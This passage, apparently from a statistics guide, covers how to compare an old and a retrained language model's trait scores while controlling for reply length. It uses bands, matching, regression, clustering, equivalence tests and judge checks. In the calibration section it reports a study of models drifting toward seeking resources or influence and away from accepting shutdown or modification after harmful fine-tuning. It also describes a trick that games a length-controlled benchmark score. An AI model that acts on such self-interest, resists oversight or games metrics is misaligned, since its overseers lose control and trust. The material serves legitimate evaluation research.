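The two models have the same openness score in every length band. Openness fell by 0.60 overall entirely because the new model writes more short replies, which score lower in both models. Agreeableness fell by 0.50 overall and is 0.40 lower in every band, so only 0.10 of its drop comes from the change in lengths.

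Statisticians call this method stratification. To get a single figure, the developer takes a weighted average of the differences in the bands. The weights don't affect the result here because the difference is the same in every band, but they matter when it varies. Suppose the new model scored the same as the old one for agreeableness in short replies, 0.4 points lower in medium ones and 0.8 lower in long ones. The average drop would be 0.60 if weighted by the old model's mix of lengths (10% short, 30% medium, 60% long), but 0.20 if weighted by the new model's mix. Both figures are correct, but for different mixes of replies, so it's clearer to report the difference in each band.

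Real bands contain a range of lengths. If "long" covers everything over 150 words, the old model's long replies may average 400 words and the new model's only 200, so much of the length difference remains. Using more, narrower bands reduces this problem. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010) cites a 1968 calculation that five groups remove at least 90% of the bias from a single variable, and says 5–10 groups are typical. But with ten bands, some might contain only a few of the new model's 20 long replies. The developer can check for both problems by listing the number of replies and their average length for each model in each band.

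### Matching replies one to one

Instead of averaging over bands, the developer can pair each reply from one model with a reply of similar length from the other and discard the unmatched replies. In the example, the number of pairs in each band is the smaller of the two models' reply counts, which gives 20 short, 60 medium and 20 long pairs, or 100 in total.

If the developer picks replies at random within each band, the matched replies should average 4.60 for openness in both models. Agreeableness should average 5.30 for the old model and 4.90 for the new one, a drop of 0.40. These differences match those found within the bands. With only 100 pairs, a real result would also need a margin of error.

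Matching discards half the data, and the discarded replies are the most typical ones. It leaves out 100 of the old model's 120 long replies and 100 of the new model's 120 short ones:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, all replies | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| New model, all replies | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Matched replies from either model | 20% | 60% | 20% |

The matched result mostly reflects medium-length replies, which make up less than a third of each model's replies. *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) notes that matching often improves the balance between groups by changing the population under study.

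*Using Balancing Weights to Target the Treatment Effect on the Treated* (2022) recommends publishing a table like this one. When two groups overlap poorly, it also suggests running two analyses, one weighted to the original population and one weighted to the cases where the groups overlap. In the example, weighting the bands by the old model's mix of lengths gives a drop in agreeableness of 0.40, the same as matching. In the variation where the gap grows with length, weighting by the old model's mix gives a drop of 0.60, while matching gives 0.40. In that case, the developer should say that the matched figure applies only to the matched mix of lengths.

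Paired replies should answer the same prompt as well as match in length. Otherwise, a reply about a bereavement could be compared with one about a router. With only one reply per prompt from each model, the two will often differ in length, so the developer could collect 20 replies to each prompt from each model and pair those closest in length. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* used a similar method for its patient descriptions. For each of 500 invented patients, the researchers looked for the pair of descriptions with the smallest difference in word count, and the median difference was 16 words.

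The developer also has to set a caliper, the largest difference in length allowed within a pair. A ratio usually makes more sense than a fixed number of words, because 50 extra words matter more in a 60-word reply than in a 600-word one. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* kept pairs in which the reply with a persona was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the one without.

A very loose caliper removes only the pairs that differ most in length. *PerSo* (2026), which tests whether models can pick the more persuasive of two Reddit comments, dropped pairs in which the successful comment was more than 4.97 times as long as the other, leaving 167 of 200 pairs. The models' accuracy fell modestly, but many of the remaining pairs could still have been very unequal in length, so the check is weak evidence about how models judge comments of equal length.

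The choice of caliper can decide the result. Chacón Sartori and García (2026), in *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared methods of selecting evidence for a model that answers research questions. A judge chose between answers based on their new method and answers based on a simpler one:

| Largest difference in length | Wins for the new method, computer science | Wins for the new method, materials science |
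|---|---|---|
| No limit | 57.4% | 58.9% |
| 400 characters | 53.3% | 56.3% |
| 200 characters | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| 50 characters | 44.8% | 54.8% |

In computer science, the new method's advantage disappeared as the caliper tightened, while in materials science most of it remained. The researchers had chosen the 200-character limit before judging any answers, so they couldn't pick the limit that gave the best result. They treated the other limits as exploratory. The developer should do the same, and should finish the matching before looking at any trait scores, as Stuart recommends.

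Like Montgomery and colleagues, Stuart warns against controlling for a variable the treatment may have changed. Length is such a variable if the retraining shortened the replies. If controlling for it is essential, Stuart suggests leaving it out of the matching and including it in the analysis of the outcome. A regression can include length in this way, but it has the same problem with hidden factors.

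### Adjusting for length with a regression

A regression can use every reply. When both models have answered the same prompts, the developer can subtract the old model's score from the new model's for each prompt, do the same for the logarithm of the length, and fit a straight line:

score difference = a + b × (difference in log length) + error

The slope b is how much the score changes with length. If two replies have the same length, the difference in log length is zero and only a remains, so a is the estimated difference in score between the models at equal length. The error is the variation in score that the line doesn't explain.

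Because this formula uses the logarithm of length, going from 50 words to 100 has the same effect in it as going from 100 to 200. This is reasonable for a score that rises more slowly as replies get longer. With base-2 logarithms, b is the change in score for each doubling of length.

In the invented example, each doubling adds 0.6 points of openness and 0.1 points of agreeableness. The old model's replies average 1.5 doublings above 50 words and the new model's average 0.5, so the average difference is −1. The fitted line passes through the averages, which gives:

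- openness: −0.60 = a + 0.6 × (−1), so a = 0
- agreeableness: −0.50 = a + 0.1 × (−1), so a = −0.40

The regression agrees with the bands because the example has no noise and the scores rise exactly as the formula assumes. If the developer fitted one line to all 400 replies using plain word counts, the new model would look 0.03 points less open at equal length, although the true difference is zero. That error is tiny, but it could be larger with real data. Stuart warns that when two groups differ a lot in their averages and spreads, regression can increase bias even if the relationship is only moderately curved. The developer should plot scores against length for each model before trusting a straight line.

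A regression can also overcorrect. Han first tried to explain the missing investment warnings with a regression on log length, but the gap reversed, so the retrained model appeared to give more warnings than the original at equal length. Han rejected this result because the retraining had itself changed the lengths. The requested-length test supports that decision, since a small gap remained in the original direction. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), concise answers seemed more faithful to their sources than verbose ones, but this gap also reversed once the researchers controlled for length. A reversal can be real, particularly when a short answer has fewer claims to get wrong, but it's a good reason to try another method.

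Matching and regression can agree on the direction of an effect but disagree on its size. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, giving models a persona raised their score for consistency across a conversation by 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Matching left this figure unchanged, but regression cut it to 0.12. Matching uses only pairs where the persona hardly changed the length, and these may be unusual. Regression uses all the pairs but assumes that the score changes linearly with length. If a developer's own results differ this much, they support a range rather than a single estimate.

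### Different slopes and missing lengths

The formula uses the same slope for both models. If length affects their scores differently, the developer can add a term:

score difference = a + b × (difference in log length) + c × (log of the new reply's length / 100 words) + error

Here, a is the difference between the models when both replies have 100 words, and c is the change in that difference each time the length doubles. In the variation where agreeableness falls by 0, 0.4 and 0.8 points in the three bands, a and c are both −0.4, so the difference is zero at 50 words and −0.8 at 200. If c is clearly different from zero, a single figure isn't enough to describe the difference between the models.

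Evaluators can also use a slope to adjust each reply's score separately. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* estimated the effect of length from concise, default and detailed answers, then adjusted scores to a reference length, which was 1,151 characters for one set of questions. This generally lowered the scores of longer answers and raised those of shorter ones. Using one slope for several models is fair only if length affects all their scores in about the same way.

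A more serious problem arises when the models have no lengths in common. Suppose the old model never writes fewer than 150 words and the new one never writes more than 100. Matching would produce no pairs, which makes the problem obvious. A regression would still produce an estimate, by extending the fitted line to lengths where it has no data. Stuart notes that the usual checks on a regression don't detect this, and describes a study in which all the heavy drug users are also heavy drinkers. No analysis of those data could separate the effects of drug use from those of drinking.

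The developer should therefore plot the lengths from both models on the same chart and, for a paired regression, also count the pairs with nearly equal lengths. Even if both models write a mix of short and long replies, *a* is still an extrapolation if the new model's reply to each prompt is less than half as long as the old model's.

Collecting more replies to each prompt might produce some of matching length. If it doesn't, the developer can ask the old model for short replies and the new one for long replies, but should analyse these replies separately because the request can change their style. If the models still have no reply lengths in common, the developer can defensibly report only the total difference between them.

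### Several replies to the same prompt

Twenty replies to one prompt contain less information than one reply to each of twenty prompts, because replies to the same prompt are all affected by it. For example, a request for comfort tends to bring out kindness in every reply. Statisticians call such a group of related observations a cluster.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard formula for the loss of information. If each prompt has m replies and their scores have a correlation of ρ with each other, the developer divides the total number of replies by

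1 + (m − 1) × ρ

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.27 between replies to the same prompt in an audit of the cultural values that models express. With that correlation, 10 replies to each of 20 prompts would give about as much information as 58 independent replies, because 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.27) is 58.

Comparing the models prompt by prompt helps, because anything the prompt adds to both scores cancels out. Miller gives the formula for the variance of the difference between two scores, A and B:

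variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean difference between paired scores is half what the developer would calculate by treating the two sets of replies as unrelated.

Pairing doesn't remove all the dependence. The new model might have become colder only when users are upset, in which case the differences for one prompt would still resemble one another. The simplest solution is to average the differences for each prompt and treat each prompt as one observation. Alternatively, the developer can use a bootstrap, which recalculates the result many times on random samples of the data. The bootstrap should sample whole prompts, with all their replies, instead of single replies. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which had 20 replies to each of 120 prompts, sampling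 single replies made the margins of error about a third too narrow.

Reworded versions of a prompt also belong to one cluster. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question and kept them together when resampling. Questions on the same topic can be related too. Chacón Sartori and García had 20 questions for each of 10 combinations of topics in each field. All four of their main comparisons were significant in a simple test, but only one remained significant after they accounted for these clusters and for running four tests.

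*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach to comparisons of three or more versions of a model.

### Length-controlled win rates

The best-known length adjustment for language models comes from AlpacaEval, an automatic test of chatbots. A model responds to 805 instructions, and a judge compares each response with a baseline model's. The model's score is its win rate, the percentage of comparisons it wins.

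Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length could change this score. The baseline, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, has a win rate of 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate against its own standard answers fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they told it to be detailed.

They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

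log-odds of a win = model + length + instruction

The model term measures how good the model is relative to the baseline. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and flattens out, so a huge difference counts for little more than a large one. Setting the length term to zero gives the predicted win rate for answers of equal length, just as *a* does in the regression on trait scores.

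With this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three instructions. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and a ranking based on human votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The developer could use the same method for a trait such as agreeableness by asking the judge which of two replies is more agreeable.

AlpacaEval's length correction can also extrapolate. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction needs both short and long answers from every model, but AlpacaEval doesn't check for them.

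Dubois and colleagues also found a way to game the length-controlled win rate. They cut nearly all of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The ordinary win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. Limiting the size of the length term reduced this to 12.2%. A version based on length bands was easier to game, and the same trick added 40.8 points.

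A retrained model could produce similar data even though the developer isn't trying to cheat. If the model gives short replies whenever it is unkind and long replies whenever it is kind, a regression would attribute much of the unkindness to length.

Another option is to give the judge reference answers of similar length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) did this for three sets of GPT-4 answers:

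| Answers | Predicted win rate at equal length (AlpacaEval's regression) | Judge's win rate against references of similar length | People's win rate against the same references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 35.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 54.1% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Written for quality | 49.4% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

The judge agreed closely with people when the answers were actually similar in length. The regression was off by 2 to 10 points, although the different reference answers could explain part of that. If the models produce enough replies of equal length, those replies are better evidence than a prediction about them.

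### Choosing a method

It usually makes sense to start by collecting several replies per prompt from both models and comparing the scores within length bands. If the lengths overlap well, a paired regression can use all the data, and matching replies by length within each prompt can check its result. Asking the models for replies of a particular length is most useful when the overlap is poor or the other methods disagree.

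| Method | Question it answers | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts and limits | How do the models' ordinary replies differ? | Many replies stop at the limit or come back empty |
| Requested length | How do they differ when a user asks for a set length? | The models comply differently, or the request changes their style |
| First k words | How do their openings differ? | The cut removes endings from one model much more than the other |
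| Length bands | How do they differ in short, medium and long replies? | A band has few replies from one model, or average lengths still differ within it |
| Matching | How do they differ where their lengths overlap? | Most typical replies drop out, or the result changes with the caliper |
| Regression | What difference does a fitted line predict at equal length? | Lengths barely overlap, slopes differ, or the gap changes sign |

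## Testing whether the remaining difference is real

After matching, agreeableness was still 0.40 points lower in the new model, and openness was the same in both. But only 100 replies from each model had a match of similar length. The drop in agreeableness could be due to chance variation in the replies, and the smaller sample could be too small to detect a real drop in openness.

### The margin of error

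The standard error is the amount by which a result would typically vary if the developer repeated the test with new replies. Suppose that the scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 in each model and that all the replies are independent. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

√(1.0² / 100 + 1.0² / 100) = 0.14

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and intervals calculated this way contain the true difference 95% of the time. For agreeableness, the interval runs from −0.68 to −0.12. This range excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, but the size of the drop is very uncertain. With all 200 replies per model, the standard error would have been 0.10, so matching made the interval about 40% wider.

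The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence:

| Design of the 100 pairs | Standard error | Agreeableness, 95% interval | Openness, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All replies independent | 0.14 | −0.68 to −0.12 | −0.23 to +0.23 |
| Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.60 to −0.20 | −0.16 to +0.16 |
| 20 prompts with five pairs each, and the differences for a prompt have a correlation of 0.27 | 0.20 | −0.80 to 0.00 | −0.34 to +0.34 |

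In the last row, the drop in agreeableness is only just significant. Grouping can have a larger effect in real tests. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated without accounting for the grouping.

Having few prompts also makes the usual correction for clusters underestimate the error. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8–12% of the time. Twenty prompts are therefore too few, however many replies the developer collects for each.

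### Whether openness stayed the same

The matched replies show no difference in openness, but the developer also needs to know how large a difference the data could be hiding.

The standard method is to test two claims: that openness didn't fall by more than a chosen amount, and that it didn't rise by more than that amount. With a 5% chance of error allowed for each claim, this is the same as checking whether a 90% interval fits within those limits. That is why openness has a 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors either side of zero, from −0.23 to +0.23.

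The equivalence bound is therefore 0.23 points, so the test can't rule out a change of 0.2, which the developer might consider important. It does rule out a drop close to the 0.60 points that openness fell before matching, so length probably accounts for most of that drop, at least in replies of the lengths that were matched.

Deciding the smallest difference that matters takes judgement, and it's easy to choose one that suits the result. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, fixed a limit of 0.3 points on a seven-point scale before running the test. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) used 0.2 standard deviations, which would be 0.2 points here, because a stricter limit would have needed impractically large samples. *PRISM* (2026) adopted a limit of 7 percentage points at a reviewer's suggestion,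 only after the main results were known, and called the analysis exploratory.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest limit the data support, as with the 0.23 above, so readers can apply their own standard. A developer who needs a yes-or-no answer should still write down the limit in advance.

To rule out a change of 0.2, the developer would need about 136 pairs:

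2 × (1.645 / 0.2)² = 135.3

But 136 pairs are enough only if the observed difference is almost exactly zero again. Even when two models are equally open, their averages will usually differ slightly, which pushes one end of the interval past the limit. The developer would need about 430 pairs for an 80% chance of success when there is truly no difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that reaching its minimum sample sizes makes a test informative but doesn't guarantee that the model will pass.

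Very large samples have the opposite problem. With 10,000 pairs, a drop of 0.03 points would be statistically significant, though no user would notice it. The drop would be well within a limit of 0.2, so the developer could correctly report that openness had changed and that the change was too small to matter.

### How small a drop the test can find

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which requires the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors. The observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors to reach significance, and the other 0.84 allow for it being smaller than the true difference.

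With 100 independent pairs, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is about 0.40 points. A true drop of 0.2 points would reach significance only about 29% of the time, so a developer who took "not significant" to mean "no change" would usually miss a drop of that size. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 400 pairs, because halving the detectable difference requires four times as many pairs.

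Collecting more replies to the same prompts also helps, but it reduces only the noise from the model answering a prompt differently each time, not the noise from the choice of prompts. In an example from Miller, 198 questions with one answer each can detect a difference as small as 13.2 percentage points. Ten answers per question reduce this to 7.5 points, but by the same formula even unlimited answers would only reduce it to about 6.6.

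Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation between a model's answers to the same question was usually larger than the variation from the choice of questions. On a set of 164 coding problems, comparing two models question by question and averaging several answers to each question reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. The gains should be larger for two versions of one model, since the same questions tend to be easy or hard for both.

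If the developer cares only about the exact prompts in the test, the choice of prompts adds no error. But users will send other prompts, so a claim about a model's disposition has to allow for both kinds of noise. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from "generalized accuracy".

### Testing five traits at once

Testing all of the Big Five creates five chances of a false positive. If no trait has changed and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

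Holm's method corrects for testing five traits at once. Each trait has a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed. The developer sorts the five p-values from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, the next below 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The method remains valid when a judge's ratings of different traits are correlated, as they often are.

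With independent replies, the p-value for agreeableness is 0.005, so the drop remains significant after correction whatever the other four p-values are. With only 20 prompts, it would be about 0.05, and the drop would not be significant after correction if that were the smallest of the five p-values. The correction also reduces power. A trait that has to meet the 0.01 threshold needs a true difference of about 0.48 points, rather than 0.40, for an 80% chance of detection.

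The count must include every trait the developer tested, even the uninteresting ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore corrects over all the comparisons. It also offers the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. This method is less strict and suits a first search for traits worth studying.

Equivalence claims need a correction too. *PRISM* made five such claims, so it used 98% intervals instead of 90%. For openness, that would widen the bound from 0.23 to 0.33 points.

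Averaging the traits into one score would avoid the correction, but it can hide a change in a single trait. In a preliminary run for the study of harmful medical advice, Kaplan found no clear change in the average of seven dispositions (−2.6 percentage points, with an interval from −8.2 to +2.4), although one of the seven had fallen by about 18 points. When Kaplan tested that disposition again with new questions, the drop was 12 points. Some shrinkage is normal because the largest drop in a first test is often partly due to luck. If agreeableness stood out among five traits, the developer should expect its difference to shrink in a second test too.

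### Calibrating the test on known changes

Standard errors describe random variation, but they can't show that the test works. A mistake in the matching code could create a difference where there is none, or the judge could miss a real one. Kaplan's study is a good model of how to check for both.

The study measured drift, meaning a change in a model's disposition after further training, in two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. It did not measure the Big Five. One set of questions tested self-interest by checking whether the model declined resources, access or influence that its task didn't require. A second set tested whether the model accepted being stopped or modified by its operator, and a third tested whether it refused harmful requests. A language model classified each reply, and the score was the percentage of replies that showed the desired behaviour.

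Self-interest and acceptance of oversight had 30 questions each, and each question had six wordings. Kaplan kept the wordings of a question together when resampling, which multiplied the variance by 1.3 to 3 for most of the harmful-advice comparisons on self-interest.

To check for false differences, Kaplan had every version of each model answer everything twice and compared the two sets of answers. The true difference between two samples of the same model is zero, so any pattern in the results would indicate a fault. On self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance. The two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points, so a 3-point change between models could also be due to chance.

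The developer can do the same by collecting a second set of replies from the old model and putting both sets through the same matching and scoring. This would reveal errors in the rest of the process, but not whether the judge rewards length. In the study of cheaper ways to run models, Kaplan compared a model with a faster version that should have produced equivalent text and found two software faults that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

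To check that the test could detect a real change, Kaplan varied the share of harmful answers in a training set of 6,000 medical questions, keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. Kaplan compared these versions with one trained only on correct answers, because any further training can change a model. Training on correct medical advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points. If Kaplan had compared the versions trained on harmful answers with the original model, that drop would have counted as an effect of the harmful advice.

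This control would also help the developer. Comparing an old model with a new one shows the combined effect of everything in the retraining. If the developer suspects one part of the data, it would be better to compare the new model with a version trained for just as long on the same data with that part replaced.

The drift in self-interest, in percentage points, was:

| Share of harmful answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
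|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The steady decline in the two right-hand columns is strong evidence that the test measures something the training changed. A trait study could use a similar series, such as versions of the old model trained on increasing shares of curt replies. If the judge can't distinguish the old model from a version trained on a large share of curt replies, a finding of "no change" in the new model is only weak evidence that the trait stayed the same.

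Kaplan also reported, for each negative result, how large a drift the test could have missed. With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers had a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9, which bounds the drift at 2.9 points. With reasoning off, the 25% version had an interval from −9.2 to +0.3. Neither change was statistically significant, but the second result is compatible with a serious drift.

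These bounds are somewhat too optimistic. Kaplan calculated them after the experiments, and the figure of 2.9 leaves out differences of up to about 3 points between the servers that ran the models. The developer should run both models on the same system in the same session.

Most of the random variation came from the models. When the classifier rescored 600 replies, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it accounted for only 2–16% of the noise in the self-interest comparisons. Kaplan concluded that more questions would improve precision more than a better scorer.

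Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, seems to find the opposite. In a safety test with three judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Ignoring such sources of variance made standard errors 53–70% too small in the safety and political examples.

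Kaplan tested whether one scorer agrees with itself, while Messing tested whether different judges agree with each other. If one judge is uniformly stricter than another, its strictness cancels out when it scores both models. Disagreement about particular kinds of reply may not cancel out, because one model may write more of them than the other. More prompts will make the developer's result more precise for one judge, but only another judge can show whether the result depends on the choice of judge.

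### Reasoning before the reply

Matching equalises the length of the visible replies. Two 150-word replies can still differ greatly in how much reasoning the model did first, and Kaplan's results show that this difference can matter more than any effect of length on the judge.

To measure it, Kaplan stopped Qwen's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer:

| Reasoning tokens allowed | 0 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
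|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in self-interest, 75% harmful answers | −20.9 | −4.7 | −1.7 | −4.4 |
| Drift in self-interest, 100% harmful answers | −39.8 | −20.4 | −15.6 | −16.9 |
| Desired answers from the version trained on correct advice | 84.4% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |

At 75% harmful answers, the drift was 21 points with no reasoning and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning, even though Kaplan's cutoff left most of that reasoning unfinished. A developer who tested only with reasoning on could easily miss the change, and a user who turned reasoning off to save money would see it.

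In the earlier table, the same version drifted by 30 points with reasoning off. The figures come from separate runs, and a gap of nearly 10 points is large for a test whose repeated samples usually agree within 3 points. The gap is another reason to compare models only within a run.

Part of the apparent recovery is a ceiling effect, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to show small differences. With reasoning on, a second scorer gave the top mark of 7 to 97% of the replies from the version trained on correct advice. It could hardly have detected a slightly better model, and a slightly worse one might still have earned mostly 7s.

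The ceiling can't explain the whole result. Allowing 256 tokens raised the correct-advice version from 84% desired answers to 94%, but it raised the 75% version from about 64% to 89%, so reasoning changed the 75% version's answers much more. Kaplan suggests that the harmful training, which contained no reasoning, mainly affected direct answers, or that reasoning makes the model's original safety training more likely to determine its answers.

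The number of tokens alone probably isn't the main factor. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots, the drift was 15 points, versus 23 without reasoning and 5 with real reasoning in the same experiment. Kaplan added this comparison after seeing the data, and it leaves some doubt about whether the dots had any effect.

Ceiling effects are a particular risk for agreeableness because chatbots are usually polite. If a judge gives both models close to the maximum score for long replies, the models will seem to converge as length increases, and the developer could mistake this for an effect of length. It helps to count the replies that get the top score at each length, and to include prompts that make it harder to be polite, such as unfair criticism from the user.

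Reasoning doesn't always change a model's character this much. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in 11 models and measured "warm restraint", which is probably closer to agreeableness than self-interest is. With reasoning on, three models improved and none got significantly worse. Large drops of 1.9 to 2.7 points appeared only when comparing separately trained reasoning and chat models, which differ in much more than reasoning. In *JaleesBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants serve as spiritual companions, switching reasoning on moved the scores of three models by 0.05 or less, a small change given that the models ranged from −0.34 to +0.23.

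Neither test measured change after narrow retraining, where Kaplan found the large effect. So the developer should use the same reasoning settings and test with reasoning both on and off.

Reasoning settings are harder to match across companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) notes that some providers let users set a token limit while others offer effort levels, and that the "minimal" setting on one Gemini model still allows a little reasoning. The study therefore reports the average number of reasoning tokens each model family used. Even within a single model, turning reasoning on or off may change more than length. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) notes that the switch also alters the template around the prompt, so it bases its claims about the amount of reasoning only on fixed token limits.

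The developer's report should give the setting, the token limit, the average amount of reasoning used and the number of replies that ran out of tokens. In Kaplan's main experiments, the version of Qwen trained on correct advice ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of the prompts, and Kaplan discarded those attempts and asked again. The later experiment suggests that replies with the longest reasoning showed more of the drift, so discarding them probably made the models look better.

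### Checking the judge

Kaplan argues that a judge used to detect change doesn't have to be perfect, because its biases cancel out if they affect both models equally. This is a good argument when the models' replies are alike in the ways that influence the judge. It fails if the judge rewards length and one model writes less, and it can also fail if the judge prefers one model's style.

Such preferences are common. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues described earlier, every judge favoured its own model's answers, placing them 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. Explicit knowledge of which model wrote an answer didn't explain the bias. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four open model families gave their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than other judges gave it. The preference remained after the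 researchers controlled for length and quality, but it shrank by 61% when they accounted for how predictable the text was to the judge, so familiarity may explain much of it.

Hiding the names of the models is still worthwhile. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten models score sets of story constraints, which carry almost no writing style. Without labels, the models didn't favour their own choices. Labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered the score, regardless of which model had chosen it. Hiding the names removes the effect of the label but not that of a familiar style, so the developer also needs a judge from a different model family.

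If the judge compares two replies directly, it should see each pair in both orders. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the judges chose a different winner in 55% of pairs when the order changed.

A second judge should confirm the difference between the models. This is a stricter test than checking whether the judges agree about individual replies. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.76 for openness but only 0.50 for agreeableness. Yet their average scores for each group of dialogues were typically closer for agreeableness, differing by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.44 for openness. The correlation may be low because most of the dialogues were about equally agreeable. The developer needs to know whether the second judge also finds a drop of roughly 0.4.

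Two judges can still share a bias that only human ratings can reveal. Contreras used three judges from different companies and never let one rate its own company's models. Across 25 models, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, while people's ratings correlated at 0.44. The judges seem to have relied on length much more than people did.

Some studies report much closer agreement with people. *PERSONA* (2026) found correlations above 0.87 between each of two judges and three experts for both ends of all five traits. But the researchers had pushed the replies towards or away from each trait by different amounts, which makes high and low examples easier to tell apart than two versions of a chatbot that differ by 0.4 points.

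The human raters shouldn't know which model wrote a reply or how the judge scored it. The raters in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* saw neither the judge's score nor the trait the model had been told to show. Kaplan's check was also blind, but it was rather small. One person labelled 20 replies and an AI assistant labelled 60.

The developer should then compare the judge with the human raters separately for each model. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) did this for work that people had produced with GPT and Claude models:

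| | Judge's average | Human average | Judge minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3.85 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| Claude | 3.56 | 3.40 | 0.16 |
| Difference between the two | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The judge gave both families higher scores than people did, but it raised GPT's scores more. This extra increase accounts for more than half of the difference between the families in the judge's scores. The sample may be too small to be sure of the exact figures.

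A small human sample might not answer the developer's question either. With 50 of the matched pairs and the same standard deviation, the 95% interval for the human ratings would extend about 0.39 points on either side of the estimate, almost as much as the drop. Having people rate all 100 pairs would be better, and having several people rate each reply would reduce the noise further.

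## Which differences have survived length control

There is little evidence on how often a difference like the 0.40-point drop in agreeableness remains when replies of equal length are compared. Many studies measure both behaviour and reply length, but few adjust the behaviour scores for length. Of the few that do, the most thorough, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, is about professional skills rather than the Big Five.

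### Answering in a professional role

The researchers collected real requests in which a user gave a chatbot a role and rewrote each one in two versions, with and without the role. Eight models answered both versions and continued each conversation with a simulated user for up to five turns.

One pair of prompts differed only in the phrase "as a data scientist". Without it, the model outlined a generic way to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries. When the phrase was included, the model chose methods suited to rare outcomes and warned that the usual fluid treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury. The response's score for expert depth rose from 1.0 to 4.2 on a five-point scale.

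A judge checked each reply against a checklist for its task, and the reply's score was the share of items it passed. Both versions of a request had the same checklist. Expert depth covers the reasoning an expert would show, such as weighing trade-offs. Procedural fidelity is whether a plan, table or piece of code is complete enough to use. Non-fabrication is high when a reply makes no unsupported specific claims, such as invented statistics.

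Replies with a role were longer, especially from the four Qwen models, so the researchers checked the Qwen results with length matching (ratios of 0.8 to 1.2) and, separately, with a regression on the difference in log length. The effects of adding a role were:

| Score | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
| Procedural fidelity | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
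| Domain correctness | +0.373 | +0.305 | +0.126 |
| Consistency across turns | +0.333 | +0.329 | +0.121 |
| Non-fabrication | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

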